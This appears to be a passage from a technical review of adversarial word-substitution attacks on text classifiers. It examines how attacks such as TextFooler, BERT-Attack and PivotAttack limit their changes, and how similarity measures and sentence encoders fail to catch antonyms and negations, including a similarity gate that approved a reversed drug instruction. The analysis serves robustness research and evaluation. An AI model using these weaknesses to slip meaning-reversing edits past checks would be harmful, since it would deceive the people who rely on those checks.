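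chrF does the same with characters. It averages precision P and recall R over sequences of one to six characters, usually ignoring spaces, and combines them as

chrF = 5PR / (4P + R)

which gives recall more weight than precision. P is the share of the altered text's sequences that occur in the original, and R is the share of the original's sequences that survive in the altered text.

For the film example, with the original as the reference, the measures give:

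| Change | Edit distance | Perturbation rate | BLEU | chrF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| film → films | 1 | 10% | 0.71 | 0.93 |
| film → movie | 5 | 10% | 0.71 | 0.84 |
| Skip → See | 3 | 10% | 0.88 | 0.91 |

BLEU scores the reversed advice as closest to the original because "Skip" is the first word, and a first word belongs to only one sequence of each length. "Film", in third place, belongs to two two-word sequences and three of each longer kind, so changing it breaks more of them. BLEU also gives "films" and "movie" the same score because it counts only exact word matches. chrF counts the letters that "films" shares with "film", but it still scores "See" above "movie". A good paraphrase of the whole sentence would score badly on both measures.

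### Distance between word vectors

Embeddings were supposed to solve this problem by placing words with similar meanings close together. Most attacks compare word vectors by cosine similarity or by straight-line (Euclidean) distance, and these are equivalent if every vector has a length of 1. The squared distance between vectors p and q is

‖p − q‖² = ‖p‖² + ‖q‖² − 2 p·q

where p·q is the sum p₁q₁ + … + pₙqₙ. If both lengths are 1, p·q equals the cosine, so

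‖p − q‖² = 2 − 2 cos(p, q)

A higher cosine always means a shorter distance, and the two measures put word pairs in exactly the same order. Some software instead converts the cosine into an angular similarity, 1 − θ/π, where θ is the angle in radians. This also preserves the order, but the numbers differ:

| Cosine similarity | Euclidean distance | Angular similarity |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.00 | 0.67 |
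| 0.75 | 0.71 | 0.77 |
| 0.9 | 0.45 | 0.86 |

A threshold of 0.5 is ambiguous because it could be a minimum cosine similarity or a maximum Euclidean distance. A minimum cosine of 0.5 allows any word whose vector is within 60 degrees of the original word's, while a maximum distance of 0.5 between unit vectors is much stricter, requiring a cosine of at least 0.875. If the vectors have different lengths, distance no longer determines cosine, and the two measures may disagree about which of two words is closer to the original.

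Other norms are harder to compare, because they depend on how many numbers each vector contains. Chattopadhyay, Goswami and Chattopadhyay (2024), in *Adversarial Attacks and Dimensionality in Text Classifiers*, attacked classifiers whose word vectors had between 100 and 1,100 dimensions. They then measured 100 pairs of original and altered texts with L2, L∞ and L1, the sum of the absolute differences. For film reviews from IMDB, the median distances were:

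| Dimensions | L1 | L2 | L∞ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 178.2 | 15.9 | 3.4 |
| 1,100 | 387.8 | 15.1 | 2.1 |

The perturbations more than doubled in L1 norm, stayed about the same in L2, and shrank by more than a third in L∞. The increase from 200 to 1100 dimensions probably explains most of this. When a perturbation of fixed L2 norm spreads evenly over more dimensions, its L1 norm grows with the square root of their number. That would multiply L1 by √(1100/200), or 2.3, and the actual factor was 2.2. An L1 limit chosen for one model could therefore be far too strict or too loose for another.

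On Twitter messages, the median L2 distance also rose, from 2.7 to 4.1, so the perturbations there may really have grown. Chattopadhyay and colleagues also conclude that distances vary more from text to text as dimensions increase. Their Twitter results support this, as the standard deviation of L1 rose from 18% to 27% of the mean. Their IMDB results are less clear, with 17% at 200 dimensions, 21% at 900 and 18% at 1,100.

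### Synonyms, antonyms and counter-fitting

A more basic problem is that opposites such as "good" and "bad" are close together. Luisto (2026), in *A visual observation on the geometry of UMAP projections*, compared synonym and antonym pairs using older word vectors, BERT and two OpenAI embedding models. The cosine similarities of the synonyms and the antonyms had much the same distribution. The vectors do contain information that separates synonyms from antonyms, because a small neural network trained on vectors from OpenAI's larger model classified about 85% of pairs correctly, though none of the test words had appeared in its training pairs. Cosine similarity loses this information when it reduces hundreds or thousands of numbers to one.

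Alzantot and colleagues used counter-fitting, which *Counter-fitting Word Vectors to Linguistic Constraints* (2016) introduced. The method adjusts trained word vectors using lists of synonyms and antonyms, while keeping other words near their old neighbours where possible. It can only separate the antonyms on its list, which probably doesn't include "skip" and "see", since they are opposites when someone is recommending a film but not in most other sentences.

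Chiang and Lee (2022), in *Are Synonym Substitution Attacks Really Synonym Substitution Attacks?*, tested how well counter-fitted vectors identify valid replacements. They used WordNet, a dictionary database that lists synonyms separately for each sense of a word. In "I highly recommend it", for instance, "commend" matches the sense of "recommend", but "urge" belongs to a different sense. Chiang and Lee checked whether a cosine threshold could separate matched synonyms like "commend" from other kinds of replacement. Their score is the area under the precision-recall curve, which is 1 for perfect separation and 0.5 for guessing:

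| Matched synonyms compared with | Score |
|---|---|
| Antonyms | 0.980 |
| Random rare words | 0.919 |
| Random common words | 0.900 |
| Synonyms in the wrong sense | 0.627 |
| Other forms of the same word | 0.433 |

Counter-fitting handles antonyms well, which is its purpose. It does little to exclude synonyms of the wrong sense, because each word has a single vector for all its senses. The score of 0.433 means that other forms of a word, such as "recommends" for "recommend", tend to be closer to it than its true synonyms are. Raising the threshold therefore removes good synonyms before it removes ungrammatical word forms.

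Near neighbours are also rarely synonyms. Among a word's 30 nearest neighbours in the counter-fitted space, Chiang and Lee found on average 0.22 synonyms in the right sense, 1.01 synonyms in the wrong sense, 1.55 other forms of the word and no antonyms. The other 27 or so fell into none of these categories. The neighbours of "team" included "appliance" and "computers", and those of "private" included "soldier" and "camera".

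WordNet may be too strict a standard, because a word can suit a sentence without being a listed synonym, and Chiang and Lee didn't ask people to judge the remaining words. Choosing replacements from WordNet doesn't guarantee good ones either. They examined 26,600 replacements by PWWS, an attack that takes its candidates from WordNet, and found only 20% matched the sense of the original word. About 75% were synonyms of the original word in a different sense, such as "cosmos" for "world" in "Around the world".

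### Sentence encoders

Many attacks also compare whole sentences, since a replacement that looks acceptable by itself may not fit its context. If e(x) is the encoder's embedding of sentence x, the constraint accepts an altered sentence x′ when

cos(e(x), e(x′)) ≥ τ

where τ is the threshold. Three encoders appear often in this literature:

- InferSent reads a sentence in both directions with a recurrent network, and keeps the highest value in each dimension. Its developers trained it on entailment. Henderson and colleagues use it in their adversarial gain score.
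- Universal Sentence Encoder (USE), from Google, learned from several tasks at once. TextFooler and many later attacks use it.
- Sentence-BERT runs BERT on each sentence and usually averages the vectors of its tokens. Its developers trained it on pairs of sentences so that the cosine between two averages would reflect similarity.

*Choosing a Text Embedding Model* (2026) points out that an encoder's measure of similarity depends on its training. An encoder trained to recognise paraphrases won't necessarily place a question close to its answer. For an attack, it matters most whether the similarity score drops when changing one word changes the meaning of a sentence.

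Chiang and Lee ran an experiment on exactly this. They took 7,600 items from AG-News, a dataset for sorting news into four topics, which other researchers had already attacked with TextFooler. The attack changes about 9 of the 39 words in an average item. At the positions where TextFooler had changed a word, Chiang and Lee inserted replacements of six kinds:

- synonyms in the matching sense
- synonyms in a different sense
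- other forms of the same word
- antonyms
- random common words, ranked about 50th to 550th by frequency in the dataset
- random rare words, ranked about 10,000th to 10,500th

They replaced between one and ten words in each item, using one kind of replacement at a time, and measured similarity to the original with the Universal Sentence Encoder (USE). Like TextFooler, they gave the encoder only the 15 words around the latest replacement.

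Similarity fell only slightly as more words were replaced. Even with ten words replaced by random common words, it stayed roughly above 0.80, while attacks usually set thresholds around 0.85 or lower. Replacing words with other forms of the same word gave the highest scores. Synonyms scored about the same whether or not they matched the original word's sense, and antonyms scored close to synonyms. These are averages, and the scores of individual sentences overlapped so much that no threshold could separate valid replacements from invalid ones.

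Using the whole sentence made the problem worse because the unchanged words raised the similarity further. Some attacks compare each new version with the previous version instead of the original, so small changes can add up. Two vectors with a cosine of 0.95 are about 18 degrees apart. Five such steps in the same direction would turn a vector by 91 degrees, leaving almost no similarity to the original, even though each step would pass a threshold of 0.95.

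Chiang and Lee repeated the test with four other encoders. Two strong general-purpose models, all-MiniLM-L12-v2 and all-mpnet-base-v2, gave results much like USE's. The other two were versions of DistilBERT and DistilRoBERTa trained on STS-B, a set of sentence pairs that people had rated for similarity. They separated antonyms from synonyms better on average, but the DistilBERT version still didn't separate synonyms in the right sense from synonyms in the wrong one. The distributor of the DistilBERT version had already marked it as outdated because of its poor embeddings, so an encoder's general quality seems to be a poor guide to how well it detects reversed meanings.

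The experiment shows that USE is a poor test of meaning, but it doesn't show that the altered news items had the wrong labels, since "shares rise" and "shares fall" are both business news. The same insensitivity would matter more in sentiment analysis, where an antonym often changes the correct label.

### Newer embedding models

Encoders have improved a great deal since USE, but individual examples still show the same weakness. *Semantic Adapter for Universal Text Embeddings* (2025) used gte-base-en-v1.5 to compare a sentence with a paraphrase that people considered almost identical and with a simple negation. The paraphrase scored 0.82 and the negation 0.94. In *Text Corpora as Concept Fields* (2026), adding "not" to a long sentence about research grants left its similarity to the original at 0.98, while a harmless variant that differed by two words scored 0.96.

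Developers may have missed this partly because most evaluations use sentences with few words in common, as *Revealing the Blind Spot of Sentence Encoder Evaluation by HEROS* (2023) notes. The paper provides 6,000 pairs with many words in common and tests 60 models on them. Fixing the problem may also have a drawback. According to *Training for Compositional Sensitivity Reduces Dense Retrieval Generalization* (2026), training encoders to notice such differences makes them generalise less well as search tools. Many search systems only need to find texts on the right subject, so their developers have little reason to accept this drawback.

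Li, Michail and colleagues (2025), in *Sentence Smith*, carried out a larger test, with 29 models. Their software converts a sentence into a graph of who does what to whom, alters the graph, and turns it back into a sentence. From "The snake bites the tiger", for example, it can produce "The tiger bites the snake". They then checked whether a model rated the altered sentence at least as similar to the original as a true paraphrase:

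| Alteration | Share of cases in which the model failed |
|---|---|
| Antonym | 31.0% |
| Negation | 29.2% |
| Swapped roles | 20.8% |
| Missing detail | 10.3% |
| More general word | 8.7% |

Two annotators checked 200 of the altered sentences and agreed that the meaning had changed in almost all of them. The models were therefore right in about 70% of the antonym and negation cases. That is better than chance but too low for a constraint, because an attacker who tries hundreds of alterations will find the cases in which the encoder fails.

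The results depended heavily on the paraphrases. In the PAWS dataset, the true paraphrases shared most of their words with the originals, and many models scored above 0.9 on a combined measure of accuracy. In the other dataset, ChatGPT had written more varied paraphrases, and the best model scored only 0.80. One model, LaBSE, fell from 0.97 to 0.54. This suggests that encoders partly measure shared words, and that negations seem so similar to the original because they change so few words.

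Frias (2026), in *Similarity Gates Approve Reversals*, separated the two effects. He measured shared words by the Jaccard index, which is the number of distinct words found in both texts divided by the number found in either. The index is 8/10, or 0.8, for each change in the film example. In his data, it was about 0.72 between an instruction and a natural reversal of it, and about 0.06 between an instruction and a faithful rewrite in different words. In direct comparisons, nine encoder configurations almost always rated the reversals as more similar to the original. In 13 of 18 tests, every reversal scored higher than every faithful rewrite.

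Frias then compared reversals with paraphrases that shared equally many words with the original. He scored each encoder by the probability that it placed a random paraphrase closer to the original than a random reversal, so 0.5 is chance. The two best encoders scored between 0.79 and 0.90, but the encoder in the working system he was auditing remained near chance. That system checks whether a rewritten instruction keeps its meaning, and it had approved all 56 instructions whose meaning had changed. One of them replaced "withhold the study drug" with "administer the study drug", and the two versions had a cosine similarity of 0.96.

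The matched comparison is the relevant one for word substitution, because a synonym and an antonym in the same position leave the same words unchanged. Chiang and Lee's experiment was also matched, and USE still failed it. A better encoder might therefore be a real improvement for these attacks, but the evidence is thin because Frias had only ten pairs in each condition and a single annotator. The best threshold also shifted by 0.11 to 0.56 depending on how many words the texts shared, so one threshold is unlikely to work for both word swaps and full paraphrases.

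Distances between a large language model's internal vectors can also miss changes in meaning. *Distance-to-Distance Ratio* (2026) replaced words with synonyms or with random words, and found that the average of all the token vectors barely distinguished the two. The final token's vector did slightly better after one replacement but lost most of this advantage after two. The paper's proposed ratio measure did distinguish them. *Finding Meaning in Embeddings* (2026) compared the effects of harmless edits and negations and found large differences between models, some of which failed to separate edits that preserved meaning from those that changed it.

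### BERTScore and BLEURT

BERTScore compares texts token by token instead of reducing each text to a single vector. BERT gives every token a vector that depends on its context, and each token is then paired with its most similar counterpart in the other text. With unit vectors xᵢ for the original and yⱼ for the altered text,

R = average over i of maxⱼ (xᵢ · yⱼ)

P = average over j of maxᵢ (xᵢ · yⱼ)

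BERTScore = 2PR / (P + R)

This gives credit for synonyms, which BLEU does not. But the score is an average, so the unchanged words can hide one important change. If nine of the ten words in the film example kept a similarity of 1 and the changed word had only 0.6, the score would be (9 + 0.6)/10, or 0.96. In practice, the unchanged words' vectors also shift a little with the new context, but each word counts for less as the sentence gets longer.

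Lin and colleagues' attacks on automated reviewers show how little BERTScore may reflect the amount of change:

| Attack | Type | Modification rate | BERTScore |
|---|---|---|---|
| PuncAttack | Character | 0.7% | 0.975 |
| DeepWordBug | Character | 0.9% | 0.982 |
| TextFooler | Word | 7.6% | 0.989 |
| BERT-Attack | Word | 13.6% | 0.983 |
| StyleAdv | Sentence | 131.2% | 0.856 |

The word attacks changed between 8 and 19 times as much text as the character attacks, yet scored slightly higher on similarity. This is partly reasonable, because a misspelling can break a word into unfamiliar pieces, while a fluent replacement has a vector much like the original word's. But a fluent replacement can still change the meaning. The paper's own example of BERT-Attack replaces "implicit relation discovery" with its opposite, "explicit relation discovery", and its example of TextFooler turns "the model"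 into "the paragon". Lin and colleagues nevertheless take the high scores as evidence that the word attacks preserved the meaning.

BERTScore's scale is also misleading, because even unrelated texts score far above zero. In the same study, two human reviews of the same paper had an average BERTScore of 0.840, and two reviews of different papers had 0.847. ROUGE-1, which measures shared words, separated them easily, with 0.41 for the same paper and 0.22 for different papers. StyleAdv's BERTScore of 0.856 is hardly higher than the score for reviews of different papers. Sentences and full reviews aren't directly comparable, but a BERTScore of 0.86 is weak evidence that two texts mean the same thing.

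BLEURT is a BERT model trained to predict the ratings that people give to translations, so its output estimates a human rating and has no simple formula. BODEGA, a benchmark for attacks on classifiers that detect misinformation, uses BLEURT as its measure of meaning.

Huang and Baldwin (2023), in *Robustness Tests for Automatic Machine Translation Metrics with Adversarial Attacks*, tested both measures, along with COMET, another measure trained on human ratings. For BERTScore, they looked for contradictions. If a translation and its altered version are nearly identical, they should be about equally similar to the reference translation. Huang and Baldwin rescaled the scores to have a standard deviation of 1. They counted a contradiction if the alteration lowered the score by less than 0.3 when they compared the two versions directly, but by more than 0.4 when they compared each with the reference.

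In one case, the attack added "good" to "a lot of Latin American ingredients". The new translation scored 0.27 below a perfect match with the original translation, but its score against the reference was 0.40 lower than the original's. With a true distance, moving a translation by 0.27 could take it at most 0.27 further from the reference, because the direct distance between two texts is never greater than the distance through a third (the triangle inequality). One minus cosine similarity can also violate this inequality, but the Euclidean distance between unit vectors can't.

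Such contradictions were rare. Across 4,000 translations from three years, the word-level attacks found them in 0.2% to 5.8% of cases, depending on the attack and the year, and the character-level attack found none. BERTScore is consistent enough for most purposes, and its insensitivity to changes of meaning is a bigger problem.

Huang and Baldwin also compared the three measures with human judgement. In one example, replacing "pot" with "casserole" in a translation lowered COMET's score by 2.4 standard deviations and the human rating by just under 1. The measures penalised the alterations significantly more than people did in 25 of 36 combinations of measure, year and attack. This may be weaker evidence against the measures than it seems, because Huang and Baldwin had kept only alterations that lowered the measure's score by more than one standard deviation. Human ratings of examples selected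 this way would probably fall by less even if the measure were right on average.

BERTScore and similar metrics can be wrong in both directions. Their scores may barely drop when "implicit" becomes "explicit", and may drop too much after a change that people consider minor. An attacker who must keep the score above a minimum benefits from the first kind of error, while the second only rules out some acceptable texts.

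### Perplexity and grammar checks

Papers often report perplexity or the number of grammar errors next to these measures, but both describe the fluency of a single text. Perplexity is how surprising a text is to a language model:

perplexity = exp( −(1/N) × Σ log p(wᵢ | w₁ … wᵢ₋₁) )

where N is the number of tokens and p is the probability that the model gives to each token after the ones before it. Lower values mean more predictable text. The original doesn't appear in the formula, so perplexity can't show how far the altered text is from it. Comparing the perplexities of both texts doesn't help either, since two unrelated sentences can be equally predictable. "See the film and buy the philip glass soundtrack cd" is as fluent as the original, and would pass any reasonable limit.

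Perplexity is still useful for excluding nonsense. Huang and Baldwin, for example, rejected alterations that raised GPT-2 perplexity by more than 10. But perplexity depends on the language model and how it divides text into tokens, so the same limit may be stricter or looser with another model.

Grammar checkers have the same limitation, and they also miss many errors. Chiang and Lee took 1,039 news items in which LanguageTool, a free grammar checker, had found no errors, and changed an average of 4.4 verbs in each to the wrong form. LanguageTool then found an average of 0.97 errors per item. For instance, it did not flag "Storage, servers bruises HP earnings update".

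A strict limit on similarity can favor ungrammatical replacements that a grammar checker misses. Morris and colleagues built a stricter version of TextFooler, which requires higher cosine similarities and allows no new errors that LanguageTool can find. In attacks on BERT with AG-News, 43% of the words it replaced became other forms of the same word, compared with 5% for the original TextFooler. These forms have the highest similarity of any replacement, and LanguageTool often misses the errors they introduce. One successful attack changed "Chavez Recall Vote" to "Chavez Recall Voted".

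## Which limits do the well-known attacks set, and how do they differ?

Text attacks may limit which words they substitute, how many changes they make, and how much the result differs from the original, but they rarely set the same limits. The table compares four well-known attacks. Ebrahimi and colleagues introduced HotFlip, and Alzantot and colleagues introduced the genetic attack. *Is BERT Really Robust?* (Jin, Jin and colleagues, 2020) introduced TextFooler, and *BERT-ATTACK* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2020) used one copy of BERT to fool another.

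| Attack | Source of replacements | Similarity limit | Cap on changes | Grammar check | Goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotFlip, characters | Any character | None, but the new word must not be in the vocabulary | 10% of characters | None | Any wrong label, with a minimum confidence |
| HotFlip, words | Any word in the vocabulary | Cosine above 0.8 between words | One or two words in practice | Same part of speech, no stop words, no other forms of the same word | Any wrong label |
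| Genetic attack | 8 nearest neighbours in a counter-fitted space | Euclidean distance of at most 0.5 between words | 20% of words for reviews, 25% for entailment | A language model keeps the 4 words that fit best | A chosen label |
| TextFooler | 50 nearest neighbours in a counter-fitted space | Cosine above 0.7 between words, plus a minimum sentence similarity | None | Same part of speech, no stop words | Any wrong label |
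| BERT-Attack | BERT's most likely words for the position | Minimum sentence similarity, and no antonyms in sentiment tasks | A set percentage of the most important words | No stop words | Any wrong label |

Stop words are very common words such as "the" and "when". TextFooler's list also includes "none", so the attack leaves that negation alone but can still change some others. In an example from Morris and colleagues, the attack changed "always watchable yet hardly memorable" to "always watchable yet just memorable", which flipped the classifier's label from negative to positive. "Hardly" and "just" are both adverbs, so a part-of-speech check would not reject the swap.

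The word version of HotFlip has the strictest rules, and it produced only 41 examples, or 2% of the sentences that the model had classified correctly. It is the only attack in the table that bans replacing a word with another form of the same word, which is why a stricter version of TextFooler could still make changes like "Vote" to "Voted".

For HotFlip's character version, Ebrahimi and colleagues also count a success only if the model gives the wrong label with at least a set confidence. When they set this minimum to 0.9, the attack still fooled the model on more than 90% of texts. By contrast, one of Alzantot's published successes would fail a minimum of even 0.5. It replaces "runner" with "racer" in "A runner wants to head for the finish line", and the model then predicts "contradiction" with 43% confidence, the highest of the three labels.

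### The word list as a limit

An attack may not need a similarity threshold if its list of replacements is narrow enough. PWWS takes synonyms from WordNet. The particle-swarm attack of Zang and colleagues uses words with the same part of speech and the same sememe, a basic unit of meaning recorded in the HowNet database. TextBugger mixes misspellings with changes to whole words. BAE and BERT-Attack take suggestions from a masked language model, which is trained to fill in missing words. According to Chen and colleagues, CLARE also looks for the vulnerable parts of a text before altering them.

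A longer list of synonyms gives the attacker more chances to succeed. When Morris and colleagues rebuilt the particle-swarm attack for TextAttack, they combined the original paper's three synonym lists so that the attack would work on any dataset. The rebuilt attack was slightly more successful, which they attribute to the extra synonyms.

A masked language model is a riskier source of substitutes because it predicts words that fit the context, whether or not they mean the same as the original. Li and colleagues give the example "I like the cat". If "cat" is masked, "dog" is just as good a prediction. They therefore leave the original word unmasked, which should make the predictions closer to it in meaning, but they acknowledge that BERT still doesn't distinguish synonyms from antonyms.

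For this reason, they remove antonyms with a dictionary, but only in sentiment tasks. Antonyms are at least as dangerous in entailment. If the premise is "A man is sleeping" and the hypothesis is "The man is asleep", changing "asleep" to "awake" changes the correct label from entailment to contradiction. Only the sentence-similarity limit could stop this change, and sentence encoders often score antonyms about as highly as synonyms.

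### One number, several limits

The number 0.5 appears in descriptions of both TextFooler and the genetic attack, but it stands for three different limits. Alzantot and colleagues use it as a maximum Euclidean distance between word vectors. TextAttack's version of their attack has the same number as a maximum "MSE" distance, which Morris and colleagues define elsewhere as the square of the Euclidean distance. For TextFooler, they report a minimum cosine of 0.5, although the TextFooler paper itself gives 0.7. If the vectors have a length of 1, all four settings convert to a cosine and an angle:

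| Setting | Stated limit | Minimum cosine | Largest angle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Genetic attack, original paper | Distance of 0.5 | 0.875 | 29° |
| Genetic attack, TextAttack | Squared distance of 0.5 | 0.75 | 41° |
| TextFooler, original paper | Cosine of 0.7 | 0.70 | 46° |
| TextFooler, as Morris and colleagues report it | Cosine of 0.5 | 0.50 | 60° |

This also explains why Morris and colleagues give the genetic attack's threshold as 0.75 when the original paper implies 0.875. Either TextAttack loosened the limit by accident, or the original software already used squared distances and the paper described them imprecisely. The TextFooler discrepancy is harder to explain from the papers alone. The 0.5 figure presumably comes from the released software. If so, the published experiments may have allowed much more distant words than the stated threshold of 0.7 would permit.

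The same cosine similarity can indicate different degrees of similarity in meaning, depending on the word vectors. HotFlip's minimum is 0.8 and TextFooler's is 0.7, but we can't tell which is stricter because Ebrahimi and colleagues don't say which word vectors they used or whether they had counter-fitted them.

The effect of a limit also depends on whether the attack compares each change with the original or with the previous version. As Alzantot and colleagues describe it, their attack picks a word from the current text and looks up that word's neighbours, so nothing seems to prevent it from replacing the same word twice. Each replacement can move the vector by up to 29 degrees, so after two the new word could be 58 degrees from the original, a cosine of 0.53. TextAttack's version prevents this by forbidding a second change to the same word.

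TextFooler's paper is inconsistent on the same point for whole sentences. Its definition of a valid adversarial example and its prose both compare the altered sentence with the original, but its pseudocode compares each candidate with the current version, which already contains the earlier replacements. Each check therefore compares two texts that differ by one word, however much the sentence has changed overall. A later line uses the original only to choose the most similar candidate among those that change the label.

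The same threshold is much stricter on a 15-word window than on a whole IMDB review, which averages 215 words. Jin and colleagues describe encoding the two sentences, but Chiang and Lee say TextFooler uses a 15-word window.

A threshold of 0.85 allows an angle of up to 32 degrees if it applies to cosine similarity, but only 27 degrees if it applies to angular similarity. The second limit is equivalent to a cosine of 0.89.

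### Limits enforced and qualities measured

Papers usually report the share of words changed and the similarity to the original, so a paper that enforces no limit on these measures can look much like one that does. Alzantot and colleagues cap the share of words their genetic attack may change, and count the attack as a failure if a text exceeds the cap. Jin and colleagues only measure the share after running their attack, TextFooler. On AG-News, TextFooler changed 22.0% of the words on average when attacking BERT, so a typical success there would have failed under the genetic attack's 20% cap for reviews.

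The TextFooler paper compares TextFooler with the genetic attack on SNLI and reports success rates of 95.8% and 70.0%, respectively. Both rates cover only texts that the victim model first classified correctly, but the attacks had to meet different conditions. The genetic attack had to turn entailment into contradiction or the reverse, while TextFooler could aim for any wrong label. The genetic attack could also change at most 25% of the words, which is two words in an average nine-word hypothesis.

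The SNLI comparison seems to use two different target models, although Jin and colleagues say it uses the same one. Their figures for the genetic attack are identical to those in Alzantot's paper, whose entailment model added up the word vectors in each sentence. TextFooler attacked InferSent, a recurrent network. The difference of almost 26 percentage points may therefore be due to the goal, the cap, the word limit or the target model as much as to a better search method.

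TextFooler enforces a minimum sentence similarity, but the paper doesn't give the value. It must have been very low for short texts, because the altered SNLI hypotheses had an average similarity of only 0.45 to the originals, with about 1.5 words changed out of eight. TextFooler compares each new version with the previous one instead of the original, but that can't explain much of the low similarity when so few words were changed. The paper's test without the constraint also suggests that the minimum was low. Removing it lowered BERT's accuracy after the attack only from 4.0% to 3.6%, and the similarity from 0.45 to 0.44. The constraint had more effect on MR, a dataset of single sentences from film reviews, where removing it lowered the accuracy from 11.5% to 6.2%.

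It is less clear whether BERT-Attack enforces its similarity limit during the search. Li and colleagues mention a threshold that filters out less similar examples, but only in a section on evaluation, and their pseudocode has no such check. They also write that the attack needs no other checking strategies once BERT has suggested the words. Perhaps they applied the filter to finished examples. If the filter used the similarity score reported in their results, its threshold can't have been above 0.40 for SNLI hypotheses, because their average score was 0.40.

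The two measures may provide less information than they seem to. Jin and colleagues found that the share of changed words closely predicted the average similarity, with an r² of 0.94 for classification and 0.97 for entailment. They take this as evidence that both measures are good, but it also suggests that, at the level of whole datasets, the sentence encoder added little information beyond the share of changed words.

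### What changes when researchers rebuild an attack

Researchers often run older attacks through TextAttack, which makes comparisons easier but can change the limits. Its version of the genetic attack allows changes to at most 20% of the words for every task, while the original allowed 25% for entailment. Taken literally, the lower cap allows one changed word in a nine-word hypothesis instead of two. The successful entailment attacks in the original paper changed 23% of the words on average, so many of them would exceed the new cap if it applies only to words in the hypothesis.

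TextAttack's version also has a different goal. It accepts any wrong label, which makes attacks on entailment easier. Because this loosens the attack while the other change makes it stricter, a success rate from TextAttack could be higher or lower than the original for reasons unrelated to the victim model.

Morris and colleagues disclose several such differences. Their benchmark results for the genetic attack come from a faster variant, which uses a language model to compare each replacement with the original word instead of the previous one. This test is stricter, so they expected a lower success rate. They expected a higher rate for BAE because TextAttack's victim models were less robust to synonyms from the counter-fitted space. Those models used ordinary word vectors, while the original victims used counter-fitted ones.

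### The sets that certified defences cover

A failed attack doesn't prove that a model is safe, since a better search might have succeeded. Certified defences try to provide such a proof. They start from a perturbation set S(x), which contains every text that the attacker may produce from x, and prove that

F(x′) = F(x) for every x′ in S(x)

where F is the model's prediction. An attack's limits define a set of this kind too. Suppose that a sentence has ten words, each word has eight permitted substitutes, and the attacker may change at most two words. The set then contains

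1 + 10 × 8 + 45 × 8² = 2,961

texts, since there are 45 ways to choose two words from ten. A computer could simply test them all. Without the cap, the set contains 9¹⁰ texts, or about 3.5 billion.

When the set of permitted texts is too large to check one by one, a model's robustness can sometimes be proved with interval bound propagation, which Huang and colleagues (2019) used. This method replaces each number inside the model with a range that covers every value the number could take for any permitted text. It calculates these ranges layer by layer. If the lowest possible score for the predicted label is above the highest possible score for any other label, no permitted text can change the prediction. The ranges are usually wider than necessary, so the method may fail to prove that a model is robust even when no successful attack exists.

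Certified defences use different perturbation sets. *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions* (Jia, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2019) covers replacements of individual words, each with its own list of substitutes. Other work limits the edit distance, so that S(x) contains every text that can be reached from the original with at most k insertions, deletions or substitutions. Morris and colleagues say Huang's method covers perturbations within some edit distance, but the title of Huang's paper mentions only "symbol substitutions", which would exclude insertions and deletions and make the set smaller.

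A proof for a word list doesn't cover most texts in an edit-distance set, and vice versa. In "Skip the film and buy the philip glass soundtrack cd", replacing "film" with "movie" is permitted if "movie" is on the list, but it takes five edits, so a proof for up to four edits doesn't cover it. Misspelling "film" as "flm" takes one edit, but "flm" isn't on any list of synonyms. Neither proof would cover Jia and Liang's attack, which adds a whole sentence.

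A proof that a model is robust to one set of changes applies only to that set and its subsets. A proof for three edits also covers two, but a proof for the eight nearest neighbours of each word doesn't cover TextFooler, which may consider up to 50. TextFooler could therefore fool a certified model without contradicting the proof, and comparing the two results would be misleading unless both used the same list of neighbours.

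A larger set of allowed texts is also not always better. Changing "Skip" to "See" takes only three edits, so a proof of robustness to three edits would guarantee that the classifier gives the reversed advice the same label. The proof shows that the prediction is the same for every text in the set, but that prediction can be correct for all of them only if they should all have the same label.

### Attacks from 2026

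Recent attacks keep many of the older conventions. *LBA* (Guo, Zhong and colleagues, 2026), *PivotAttack* (Liang and colleagues) and *RL-ATTACK* (Chen and colleagues) all report the share of words or tokens changed and the similarity measured by the Universal Sentence Encoder, which dates from 2018. None sets a minimum for that similarity.

| Attack | Enforced | Scored or measured |
|---|---|---|
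| LBA | Same part of speech | Share of words changed, similarity, grammar errors, perplexity |
| PivotAttack | 50 nearest neighbours in a counter-fitted space, and a moving cap on words changed | Similarity, grammar errors |
| RL-ATTACK (entailment) | At most 3 tokens changed | Similarity, share of tokens changed |

LBA combines its measures into a single score that guides the search:

Q = 0.25 S + 0.50 C + 0.15 G + 0.10 P

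S is the similarity to the original, and C is the reduction in the number of changed words since the first successful version. G is 0 if the latest change adds grammar errors relative to the current version, and 1 otherwise. Low similarity alone can't rule out a text, because better scores on the other terms can make up for it. The printed formula for P, the perplexity term, seems to have the wrong sign. P rises as the altered text becomes less predictable, so adding it to Q rewards less fluent text. The software may well reward more fluent text instead.

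LBA's main comparison is unusual because all five attacks have the same success rate, which is 90.7% for BERT on MR with 50 queries. LBA and its four rivals start with the same random replacements, which continue until the label changes, and only then try to improve the text. They differ in the share of words changed, from 14% for LBA to 31% for the worst rival. The shared starting point makes their search methods easier to compare, but the success rate means little alone because it includes texts with almost a third of their words replaced. TextFooler, which has stricter limits, succeeded on 13.7% with the same number of queries.

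PivotAttack does enforce a cap, but the cap changes during the attack:

h = min(h_max, h_base + B / L)

B is the number of queries left and L is the number of words in the text. Liang and colleagues set the base to 10% but don't state the maximum. With 20 queries left, the formula gives a cap of about 25% for a 133-word review. For an 18-word sentence, the formula gives more than 100%, so only the unstated maximum applies. A larger query budget can therefore raise the cap. When Liang and colleagues fixed the cap at 10%, the success rate on MR fell from 50.6% to 47.2%.

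Against Gemma 3 on Yelp reviews, PivotAttack changed only 0.6% of the words on average. That is 0.8 of a word in a review of average length (133 words), but an attack should need to change at least one word to change the model's label. The average probably includes texts that the model misclassified from the start and the attack never altered, unless the successes were mostly on unusually long reviews. This fits the earlier evidence that PivotAttack's success rates include such errors.

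Liang and colleagues report similarity and grammar errors only for Yelp reviews with BERT as the victim model. All six attacks they compared scored between 99.3% and 99.5% on similarity. These high scores are weak evidence that the meaning survived, because the attacks changed so few words in such long texts.

RL-ATTACK includes a reward for similarity in its attacker's training, but the final version gives that reward a weight of zero. Chen and colleagues also acknowledge having no explicit constraint on grammar.

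On SNLI, RL-ATTACK reportedly changed 5.1% of the tokens, compared with 18.5% for TextFooler. These figures probably have different denominators. An average hypothesis has eight words, and 5.1% of eight is less than half a word. If RL-ATTACK's figure also counts the 18-word premise, which the attack does not change, it amounts to 1.3 of 26 tokens. TextFooler's 18.5% of eight is 1.5 words, so the two attacks may have changed nearly the same amount of text.

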